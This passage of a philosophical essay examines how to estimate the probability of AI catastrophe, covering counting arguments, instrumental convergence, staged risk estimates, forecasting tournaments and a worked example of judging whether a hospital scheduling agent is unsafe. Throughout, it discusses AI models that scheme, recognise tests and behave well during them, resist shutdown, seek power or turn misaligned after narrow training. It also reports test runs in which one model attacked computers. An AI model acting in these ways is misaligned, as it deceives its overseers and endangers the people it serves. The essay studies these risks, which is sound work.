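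If everything depends on what training favours, experiments may be a better guide than any count of possible goals. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes one in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right rather than to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the AI learned to go to the coin. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the AI didn't learn any of them.

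Newer experiments with language models show that training can also generalise in ways developers don't want. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. Training on similar code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Counting the goals compatible with each set of examples would not alone have given any reason to expect this difference.

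The cybersecurity scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran in 2026 support a similar point. The number of goals compatible with good performance is presumably about as vast for each of the eight models, so it can't explain why one attacked in 60% of its runs and others never did. The difference probably comes from how the companies trained the models, or how well the models recognised the test. An attack in such a scenario needn't be part of a plan to gain power, so these rates don't measure how often the models scheme.

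In principle, knowledge of this kind could replace indifference completely. Suppose researchers trained a thousand models by the same method from different random starting points and found that thirty were schemers. The probability that the next model from the same process is a schemer would then be about 3% under almost any initial distribution. But nobody has a test that reliably identifies schemers, and the models people worry about most will be more capable than any researchers have studied.

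The second problem resembles Goodman's puzzle about green and grue. Compare two hypotheses:

- Training produces models that do what their developers intend.
- Training produces models that do what their developers intend until they are able to take over.

Suppose one hypothesis says that AI models will always behave well, and another says that they will behave well only until they can take over. Both predict the same behaviour from every model that can't take over, so good behaviour by such models can't change the odds between them. Most people find the first hypothesis simpler, but the second isn't as contrived as grue, because a model that understands its situation could have a reason to behave well until it can take over. Evidence from inside the models might help, if researchers could learn to read their goals directly. Otherwise the odds have to come from the initial distribution.

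### Random desires

A related group of arguments is about what we should expect AIs to do if we know nothing about what they want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that some means, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals, improving oneself and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals. This thesis is called *instrumental convergence*. He took it as a reason to think that the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine is existential catastrophe.

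Alexander Turner and his co-authors formalized part of this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, a robot might be able to let someone switch it off, or stay on and go to the kitchen, the garden or the garage. Any four different values for the robot can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value belongs to one of the three places. So if every assignment is equally likely, the robot has a 75% chance of doing best by staying on.

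Turner and his co-authors proved much more general results of this kind. Roughly, if an environment has the right symmetries, then for most rearrangements of any set of values, it is best to keep more options open. Inferring "probably" from "most arrangements" requires the further assumption that all the arrangements are equally probable, which the theorem doesn't make.

The 75% also depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the robot cares only about whether it is on or off, there are two outcomes, and the probability that it does best by staying on is 50%. If we distinguish a hundred places in the garden alone, the probability is 102/103, or about 99%. Training also doesn't assign values at random, since developers who want the robot to accept being switched off will try to make it value "off" when they ask for it. Turner later wrote an essay rejecting the prominent counting arguments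 for deceptive AI.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studies an imaginary AI called Sia, whose basic desires are chosen at random and who always acts rationally on them. He finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. But these biases can conflict, since having more choices later may make the future less predictable. When asked which bias would be stronger in a particular case, Gallow said he had no idea.

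To get even these results, Gallow has to assign probabilities to Sia's possible desires. He assumes, among other things, that how much Sia likes some possible worlds is independent of how much she likes others. But real desires are related, and an AI that likes a world with a thousand paperclips will presumably like one with a thousand and one. Gallow accepts that this is the natural place to object, but asks critics to say which distribution he should have used instead. This is reasonable, because anyone who says that "most" goals lead to the pursuit of power also needs a distribution.

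Philosophers also dispute the bias towards keeping one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals. In any case, a tendency to stay switched on is far from a tendency to kill everyone, and Gallow concludes that the biases he finds support Bostrom's prediction at best weakly.

### Multiplying stages

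One can avoid a distribution over goals by breaking a catastrophe into stages and estimating each stage separately. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an earlier report, Carlsmith did this for catastrophe by 2070. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier stages have happened:

| Stage | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
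| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost almost all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. The product is quite sensitive to small changes in them. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

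Carlsmith's figures aren't initial probabilities, because he based them on what he knew about AI at the time. Someone who now knows that the first two stages have happened can give those stages a probability of 1, which raises the product to about 10%. But what this person has learned may also affect the probabilities of the later stages, so those need to be reconsidered too.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) instead distinguish ways humanity could survive. They start from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways this could be avoided: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming that powerful, people ban the research, powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or we reliably detect and disable any whose goals would. According to *AI survival stories, types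 of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), this reverses the usual approach, which assumes survival and asks what might go wrong.

One might expect the reversal to produce a higher probability of doom, but it needn't. Suppose each route has a 50% chance of saving us if the earlier ones have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, and the probability of that is 0.5^4, or about 6%. A catastrophe that needs four stages, each with a 50% chance, has exactly the same probability. To get a high figure from the same 50%, one has to suppose that survival needs several things to go right:

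| Number of stages, each 50% likely given the earlier ones | Probability of catastrophe if it needs all of them | Probability of catastrophe if survival needs all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The figures in this table don't depend on any facts about AI. Someone who gives each stage 50% for lack of a better idea can get almost any answer by adding more stages to one side. This is the principle of indifference again, applied to one stage at a time. Dividing a stage in two doesn't change the overall probability if one adjusts the figures. A stage with a probability of 50% can become two stages of about 71% each, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

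It is easy to forget that the probability of each survival route is conditional on the earlier routes having failed. If powerful AIs turn out to have dangerous goals, that may be because nobody understands AIs well, in which case nobody is likely to be good at detecting the dangerous ones either. If each of the four routes has only a 10% chance once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.9^4, or 66% instead of 6%.

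Dividing a catastrophe into stages can still give bounds on its probability, provided the individual figures are right. Carlsmith's report covers AI systems that seek power, and omits catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI to kill. The product of his figures is therefore a lower bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind by 2070. If Cappelen and colleagues have overlooked a way to survive, multiplying the chances that their four routes to survival fail gives an upper bound on the probability of destruction.

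### Sceptics and worriers

Forecasters disagree about whether it is extinction or survival that requires many conditions to hold together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together eleven people sceptical about AI risk and eleven concerned about it. One of the concerned participants, under the alias Yael, summed up an argument on the sceptics' side as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and one on her own side as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive".

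The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, debated online and held moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

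The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their figures, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't seem to explain their disagreement.

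The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely, but would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant thought it 25% likely, and would put the probability of catastrophe at 25% if it happened and 23% if it didn't.

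Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The participants didn't say what they would think if several cruxes were settled at once, so nobody knows how much of the gap near-term evidence could close in total. The other 95% therefore can't be assumed to come from deeper differences in outlook, and the study gives no percentage for the share that does.

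The study describes how the two groups' outlooks differ. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for many large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

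The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. Much of the disagreement about 2100 may therefore be about how soon things will go wrong and how badly.

Neither outlook is an initial distribution in Williamson's sense, because both rely on knowledge of history. Both groups could know that most change is slow and that humans wiped out many large mammals. They disagree about how much each fact bears on AI, which depends on *P*. The disagreement is large enough to persist despite a good deal of evidence, since moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would require evidence that favours catastrophe by about 200 to 1.

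Later evidence comes from a larger tournament that the same institute ran in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

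This suggests that the sceptics' expectation of slow change was a poor guide to AI progress. But the sceptics and the experts were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, and both expected too much of climate technology. People's accuracy was also almost unrelated to how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Their track records therefore don't yet show whose starting point is better for judging the risk of catastrophe.

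### A number, a bound or an ordering

None of these arguments fixes a number for the initial probability of an AI catastrophe. The counting arguments give different results depending on which possibilities one counts, and the arguments that multiply probabilities depend on the figure someone assigns to each step. Anyone who says 99% because bad goals outnumber good ones, or 0.1% because many things would have to go wrong, needs further reasons for the weights they give to those goals or steps.

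Some comparisons of probability hold however one divides the possibilities. For example, a catastrophe that needs six stages can't be more probable than the least probable of them. But these comparisons follow from the axioms of probability alone, so they would hold even if AI were harmless.

Bounds can be more informative. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, not randomness. Its example is a die that you know is fair, with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, whatever you think about those three sides.

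We can treat the disputed probability of scheming in the same way. Suppose a forecaster is confident that there is an 80% probability that companies will build AI capable of taking over, and a 30% probability that such an AI would cause a catastrophe if it schemed. She has no idea how likely it is to scheme. The probability of a catastrophe caused by scheming is then between 0 and 24% (80% × 30%). If experiments on training later convince her that such an AI is at most 10% likely to scheme, the upper limit falls to 2.4%.

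The 80% and the 30% also depend on the initial distribution, so her bound is only as reliable as those two figures. But she no longer has to decide how many possible goals there are. On Williamson's view, the probability on her evidence is still a single number, even if she can defend only a range.

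## Working out, reporting and checking a figure

Anyone who estimates the probability of a danger, or approves someone else's estimate, must choose initial weights and combine them with what they know. The following invented case is about a single AI system and is small enough to work through completely.

### One agent and its tests

Joan advises a hospital that is thinking of buying an AI agent to manage its appointments. She has to say how probable it is that the agent is unsafe. She first defines "unsafe" to mean that the version on sale on 1 December 2026 would attack outsiders' computers in ordinary use when this helped it finish a task. Her figure will be the probability of this on what she knows on that date, regardless of how worried she feels.

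She distinguishes three possibilities. The agent may be safe, unsafe in a way the developer's tests usually catch, or unsafe in a way they miss, for example because it recognises tests and behaves well during them.

Then she decides what she knows about the tests. If she has gone through the logs herself, she may know that the agent passed. If she has only read the developer's announcement, she knows that the developer reported a pass, which is weaker. She may be convinced that the agent is safe, but she can't know this from a pass if agents that fool such tests are a serious possibility. She looks for later news that casts doubt on the tests and finds none.

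Next she needs the probability of each possibility before she takes the tests into account. No known argument settles these probabilities, so she tries an optimistic set (0.90, 0.08 and 0.02) and a pessimistic one (0.50, 0.30 and 0.20). Williamson's initial distribution comes before all investigation. Each set is a guess at what that distribution gives once Joan has conditioned it on everything she knows about AI except the tests, so it is initial only in relation to them.

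She also has to say how probable a pass is in each case. A safe agent always passes, and so does an agent whose fault the tests miss. An agent of the kind that the tests usually catch passes one time in ten. With the optimistic weights, and a pass that Joan knows about, the calculation is:

| Possibility | Initial weight | Probability of a pass | Weight × probability | Probability after the pass |
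|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 1 | 0.900 | 96.98% |
| Unsafe, usually caught | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.86% |
| Unsafe, missed | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 2.16% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.928 | 100% |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.928. The two unsafe rows add up to 3.0%.

If Joan knows only about the announcement, the 0.1 in the second row has to rise, because a developer might report a pass when the agent failed. Suppose this happens in two out of nine failures. An agent that the tests usually catch then has a 0.1 chance of passing and a 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2 chance of failing but being reported as passing, for a total of 0.3. The other two rows stay the same.

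| What Joan counts as known | Probability that the agent is unsafe, optimistic weights | Probability that the agent is unsafe, pessimistic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the tests | 10% | 50% |
| The developer reported a pass | 4.7% | 36.7% |
| The agent passed | 3.0% | 31.5% |
| The agent is safe | 0% | 0% |

Counting "the agent is safe" as known changes the figure most, because it reduces it to zero whatever the weights are. If Joan avoids that mistake, the weights matter most. Changing them multiplies the figure by about eight or ten, while knowing about the pass itself instead of the announcement lowers it by only about a third or a seventh.

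Most of the remaining risk comes from faults that the tests miss. Even if the tests caught every other fault, a pass would leave a risk of 2.2% with the optimistic weights and 28.6% with the pessimistic ones. Joan would therefore gain little by asking the developer to repeat the tests. She would learn more from a different kind of test, or from evidence about how often agents fool the current tests.

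### From one agent to p(doom)

A p(doom) is about many systems, most of which nobody has built yet, and one can't calculate it by adding up figures like Joan's. Suppose there are a hundred agents, each with a 3% probability of being unsafe. If their faults are independent, the probability that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. If they all come from one training method that makes either all of them safe or all of them unsafe, that probability is still 3%.

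For an unsafe agent to cause a catastrophe, it must also have the capability and the opportunity, and it must act before anyone stops it. These steps depend on one another and on what governments and companies do. A full p(doom) also has to include catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI, even if the AI does exactly what they ask.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that such averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 5%, which is not close to either. On Williamson's view, the 5% is still the evidential probability if those are the two chances the evidence leaves open. But the 0.1% and the 10% are worth publishing too, because they show how much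 the figure might change if we learned which was right.

### What to put in a report

One prominent proposal, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes, is that people should assert only what they know. By that standard Joan shouldn't simply announce that the risk is 4.7%, because she doesn't know that the optimistic weights are right. She does know what follows from them, so she can write:

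> On what Joan knew on 1 December 2026, the probability that the version of the agent then on sale would, in ordinary use, attack outsiders' computers to finish a task is between 4.7% and 36.7%. She counts as known that the developer reported a pass, but not that the agent passed. The lower figure assumes initial weights of 0.90 for a safe agent, 0.08 for one with a fault that the tests usually catch and 0.02 for one with a fault they miss. The higher figure assumes 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Both assume that an agent with a fault the tests usually catch would get a good report 30% of the time. The range reflects only the choice of weights.

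This report gives the hypothesis and the date, the propositions about the tests that Joan relies on, her assumptions, and the reason for the range. She needn't list everything she knows. A proposition belongs in the report if removing it from her evidence would noticeably change the figure, or a reader might reasonably doubt that she knows it.

The same form would suit a p(doom), though it would take more space. A researcher could say which outcome they mean and by when, which claims about AI they take as settled, and what probability they would give under different starting assumptions. Someone who disagreed could then change one assumption and recalculate, which they couldn't do if told only "5%".

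### What a checker should look for

Four mistakes are easy to make, and some of them are hard to see in the final number.

- Joan may enter a belief as knowledge. Suppose she is sure that the tests miss nothing, and deletes the third possibility. A known pass then brings the risk down to 0.9% or 5.7%, depending on the weights, instead of 3.0% or 31.5%. A checker can ask what evidence would make her restore the third possibility. If she can't think of any, she has probably never treated it as an open question.
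- She may enter a rate as an outcome. The tests catch nine in ten agents with a fault of the usual kind, and it is tempting to infer that they *would have caught this one*. Here the mistake lowers the optimistic figure only from 3.0% to 2.2%, because most of the risk lies elsewhere. If there were no faults that the tests miss, it would lower the figure to 0.
- She may hide an initial weight. With the optimistic weights, 28% of unsafe agents pass. Someone who reads this might conclude that an agent that has passed is 28% likely to be unsafe. They seem to have assumed nothing about how common unsafe agents are, but working backwards shows that their answer is right only if the agent was 58% likely to be unsafe before the tests.
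- She may use one range for two kinds of doubt. If she isn't sure whether her reading of the logs gave her knowledge of the pass, she might report "3.0% to 36.7%". This combines her doubt about what she knows, which accounts for the difference between 3.0% and 4.7%, with her doubt about the weights, which accounts for far more. An independent audit of the logs could settle the first but would barely affect the second.

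A checker who finds none of these mistakes can still disagree with the figure, but should be able to say which weight or item of knowledge they dispute.

### Acting on the figure

Suppose that buying the agent will gain the hospital an amount *G* if the agent is safe and lose it an amount *L* if it isn't, compared with not buying it. Buying then has the higher expected value when:

***P*(safe) / *P*(unsafe) > *L* / *G***

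With the optimistic weights, if Joan knows about the pass, the odds on safety are 0.900 to 0.028, or about 32 to 1. So the hospital should buy if the possible loss is less than about 32 times the gain. If she knows only about the announcement, the limit is about 20 times the gain. With the pessimistic weights, the two limits fall to 2.2 and 1.7 times the gain, respectively.

Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use in a calculation like this. On the traditional subjective view, they are the decision-maker's own credences, but acting on unreasonable credences seems irrational. In *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, Fassio and Gao repeat Greco's example of a man who is convinced that Martians are conspiring against him and so buys large quantities of tin foil to make protective hats.

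Knowledge-based decision theory uses evidential probabilities instead. Fassio and Gao doubt that this is an improvement. In their version of a well-known example, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. The rescuers can block one shaft or neither. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. What the rescuers already know makes it 99% probable that the miners are in shaft A, but they have no time to work this out. Blocking shaft A saves 9.9 miners in expectation, so according to the theory they should block it. Yet as far as they can tell, the miners might be in either shaft, and blocking neither seems to be the responsible choice.

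A regulator who has read thousands of pages of test results but hasn't had time to combine them is in a similar position. The evidential probability may strongly favour one decision and still be no use to her. Williamson would again reply that other theories sometimes fail to guide people too. Fassio and Gao think that theories based on credences fail much less often, which seems right. So it is sensible to treat evidential probability as the standard for whether a figure is correct, and to allow that someone who couldn't work it out in time may have a good excuse for acting on something else.

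Hawthorne and Stanley argue in *Knowledge and Action* that people should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if they know it. If a doctor uses a needle without knowing that it is safe, we blame her even if no harm results. If a surgeon performs a risky operation on the grounds that the patient will not die, she reasons badly, even if the operation is worth the risk and the patient survives.

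Hawthorne and Stanley argue that people can still act on probabilities, because they can know probabilities too. Joan can't use "the agent is safe" as a reason to buy it, but she can use "the agent is very probably safe" if she knows that. If she doesn't, she can still use the facts that make the agent's safety probable. In their example, a driver who has asked five people the way to a restaurant can turn left because three of them pointed left, without thinking about probabilities. Similarly, the hospital's directors could cite the pass and the kinds of fault the tests can catch as reasons for their decision, but only if Joan's report includes these facts as well as the percentage.

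### High stakes and long odds

If everything one knows has probability 1, knowing something seems to justify any bet on it. Weatherson knows what he had for breakfast, but wouldn't bet on it at odds of a billion to one. He also describes Blaise, who has learned from a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. A supernatural visitor offers Blaise a bet on the date. If it is right, a baby somewhere will feel one second of pure joy, and if it is wrong, all of humanity will suffer for ever. Blaise accepts and wins, but he seems to have done something terrible.

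Weatherson sorts the possible responses to such cases into four families:

| Family | Did he know the date when he read the book? | Does he know it when he is offered the bet? | Is it rational to take the bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | No | No | No |
| Epistemicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pragmatist | Yes | No | No |
| Orthodox | Yes | Yes | No |

Weatherson is a pragmatist, and thinks most philosophers who write about these cases are orthodox. He objects that the orthodox view makes a sensible person say odd things. If she were asked why she refused the bet, she would have to reply that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been.

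Weatherson thinks that long odds destroy knowledge, whereas other pragmatists say that high *stakes* do. Odds can be long even when little is at stake. In Weatherson's example, Darja has read the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination in a reliable book, and can win $50 by giving it correctly. She should obviously look it up on her phone first, since that takes almost no effort. Weatherson thinks the best explanation is that, in this situation, she doesn't know the date. In the formula, *G* is the tiny effort she saves by not checking, so *L*/*G* is enormous although *L* is only about $50.

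A cheap extra safety test raises the dogmatism paradox again. If Joan knew the agent was safe, even a free test would seem pointless to her, unless she followed Salow and asked whether testing would be better *if it makes a difference*.

*Robbery, Pragmatic Encroachment, and the Knowledge Norm of Action* (2018) says that Williamson would resist the view that stakes affect what people know, but argues that he should accept it. His framework makes it hard to hold the orthodox view, that stakes don't affect knowledge, while using evidential probability to guide action. Weatherson shows why with the example of Parveen, who glimpses her old friend Rahul across a restaurant in Michigan, though she thought he was living in Italy. She can win $50 by choosing either "Two plus two equals four" or "Rahul is in this restaurant" and saying correctly whether the sentence is true. She should plainly choose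 the arithmetic. But if she knows that Rahul is there, both sentences have a probability of 1 on E=K, and her expected winnings are $50 either way.

The remaining epistemicist reply is that choosing Rahul is rational but reveals a bad habit. Hawthorne and Stanley suggest something like this as one of two ways to defend their own view. The other is to say that knowledge disappears when the stakes rise. A person can act correctly on what she knows and still show a disposition that would lead to disaster in cases that look the same to her. This fits well with Williamson's use of dispositions to explain what is good about the beliefs of someone deceived by a demon. The reply is less satisfying for a regulator, who has to decide whether to allow a particular release and needs to know more than whether the company has bad habits.

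Stakes can also matter without changing what anyone knows. *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* describes Mikkel Gerken's view that the support a premise needs depends on the decision, and can be more than knowledge requires. Williamson says that people may be less willing to rely on a proposition when more is at stake. He adds that they can rely on one for a limited purpose without believing it, as engineers do when they calculate with Newton's mechanics, which they know to be strictly false. A hospital could plan its staffing on the assumption that the agent will work, and still keep paper records in case it doesn't.

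The dispute can affect Joan's figure. Suppose she knows from the logs that the agent passed. On Williamson's view, the optimistic figure is 3.0% whether she is writing a newsletter or deciding whether to connect the agent to every ventilator in the hospital. A pragmatist could say that in the second case she no longer knows the agent passed, and should act on a figure of 4.7%. She can avoid this disagreement by reporting both figures and saying which one assumes she knows the agent passed.

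At the other extreme, some risks seem small enough to ignore. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, points out that under expected utility theory we can never ignore a risk. Suppose a stranger threatens to start a nuclear war that will kill several billion people unless you give him your wallet. Even if the probability that he is telling the truth is one in a billion, refusing leads to several deaths in expectation, so the theory implies that you should hand over the wallet. If we instead ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. With a threshold of 0.1%, we would ignore a 3% risk if somebody listed it as 300 separate faults with a probability of 0.01% each. Smith prefers to measure some risks by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of by its probability. By that measure we might be able to ignore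 the stranger's threat, but Joan would still have to worry, because it would hardly be abnormal for an agent to pass tests that are known to miss some faults.

### Whether governments should use such figures

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they distinguish three ways a forecaster might justify such a figure to a sceptic.

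One way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI is to count how often similar things have happened, as insurers do with car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing in the past is similar enough. Another way is to derive the figure from a theory. This partly works for asteroids, because physics relates the frequency of large impacts to that of small ones, but there is no comparable theory of technology and government. The remaining way is to rely on forecasters' judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

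A good track record wouldn't show whose judgement to trust, because scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports that probability, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

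Their argument also has a political premise, that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that it must be able to explain the figures it acts on. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they think forecasts of AI's progress or economic effects can be useful. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction.

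The strongest reply starts from that last claim. A reader commenting on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle about the use of state power, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

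Defenders of forecasting add that officials can't avoid estimating. Officials who call a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" are estimating it in words that people understand differently. But people also interpret numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who gives weight to the tournament's figures to prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts'. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress since then counts against that advice. But accuracy has no clear link to views about catastrophe, which supports the claim that we can't use track records to decide whom to believe about extinction.

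Another comment on the essay raised a difficulty for both sides. Astronomers may give a low probability of extinction because they expect us to deflect any dangerous asteroid, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme because the figure is low. The risk without the programme is easy to calculate for asteroids, but it is unclear what "no safety measures" would mean for AI, because the same work often makes a product both safer and more useful. A government choosing between two policies therefore needs a probability conditional on each policy, which a single p(doom) does not provide.

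Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about credences. If worried people are more likely to become forecasters, or if forecasters copy one another, their published figures will be poor evidence of the risk, but this doesn't affect how strongly anyone's knowledge supports the claim that a catastrophe will happen. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about guesses and still agree with Williamson that the probability on a person's evidence is a definite number.

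The demand for justification is more damaging. Evidential probability depends on both knowledge and an initial distribution. A government can show the public what it knows, but it can't show that 0.02 is a better starting weight than 0.20 for the faults that tests miss, unless it has frequencies or the kind of theory that Narayanan and Kapoor say is lacking. An official who said the correct weights were objective, but couldn't explain how she had found them, would be no more able to persuade a sceptic than one who admitted to guessing.

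Some decisions don't depend on the disputed weights. If the loss from a faulty agent would be fifty times the gain from a safe one, the hospital should not buy on any of Joan's four non-zero figures for an agent with a real or reported pass. If the loss would only equal the gain, it should buy on all four. If the loss would be ten times the gain, it should buy on the optimistic weights but not on the pessimistic ones, and more careful calculation can't settle the matter. The hospital can look for a test that catches the remaining faults, or reduce the possible loss, for example by letting the agent use only a network that isn't connected to the internet.
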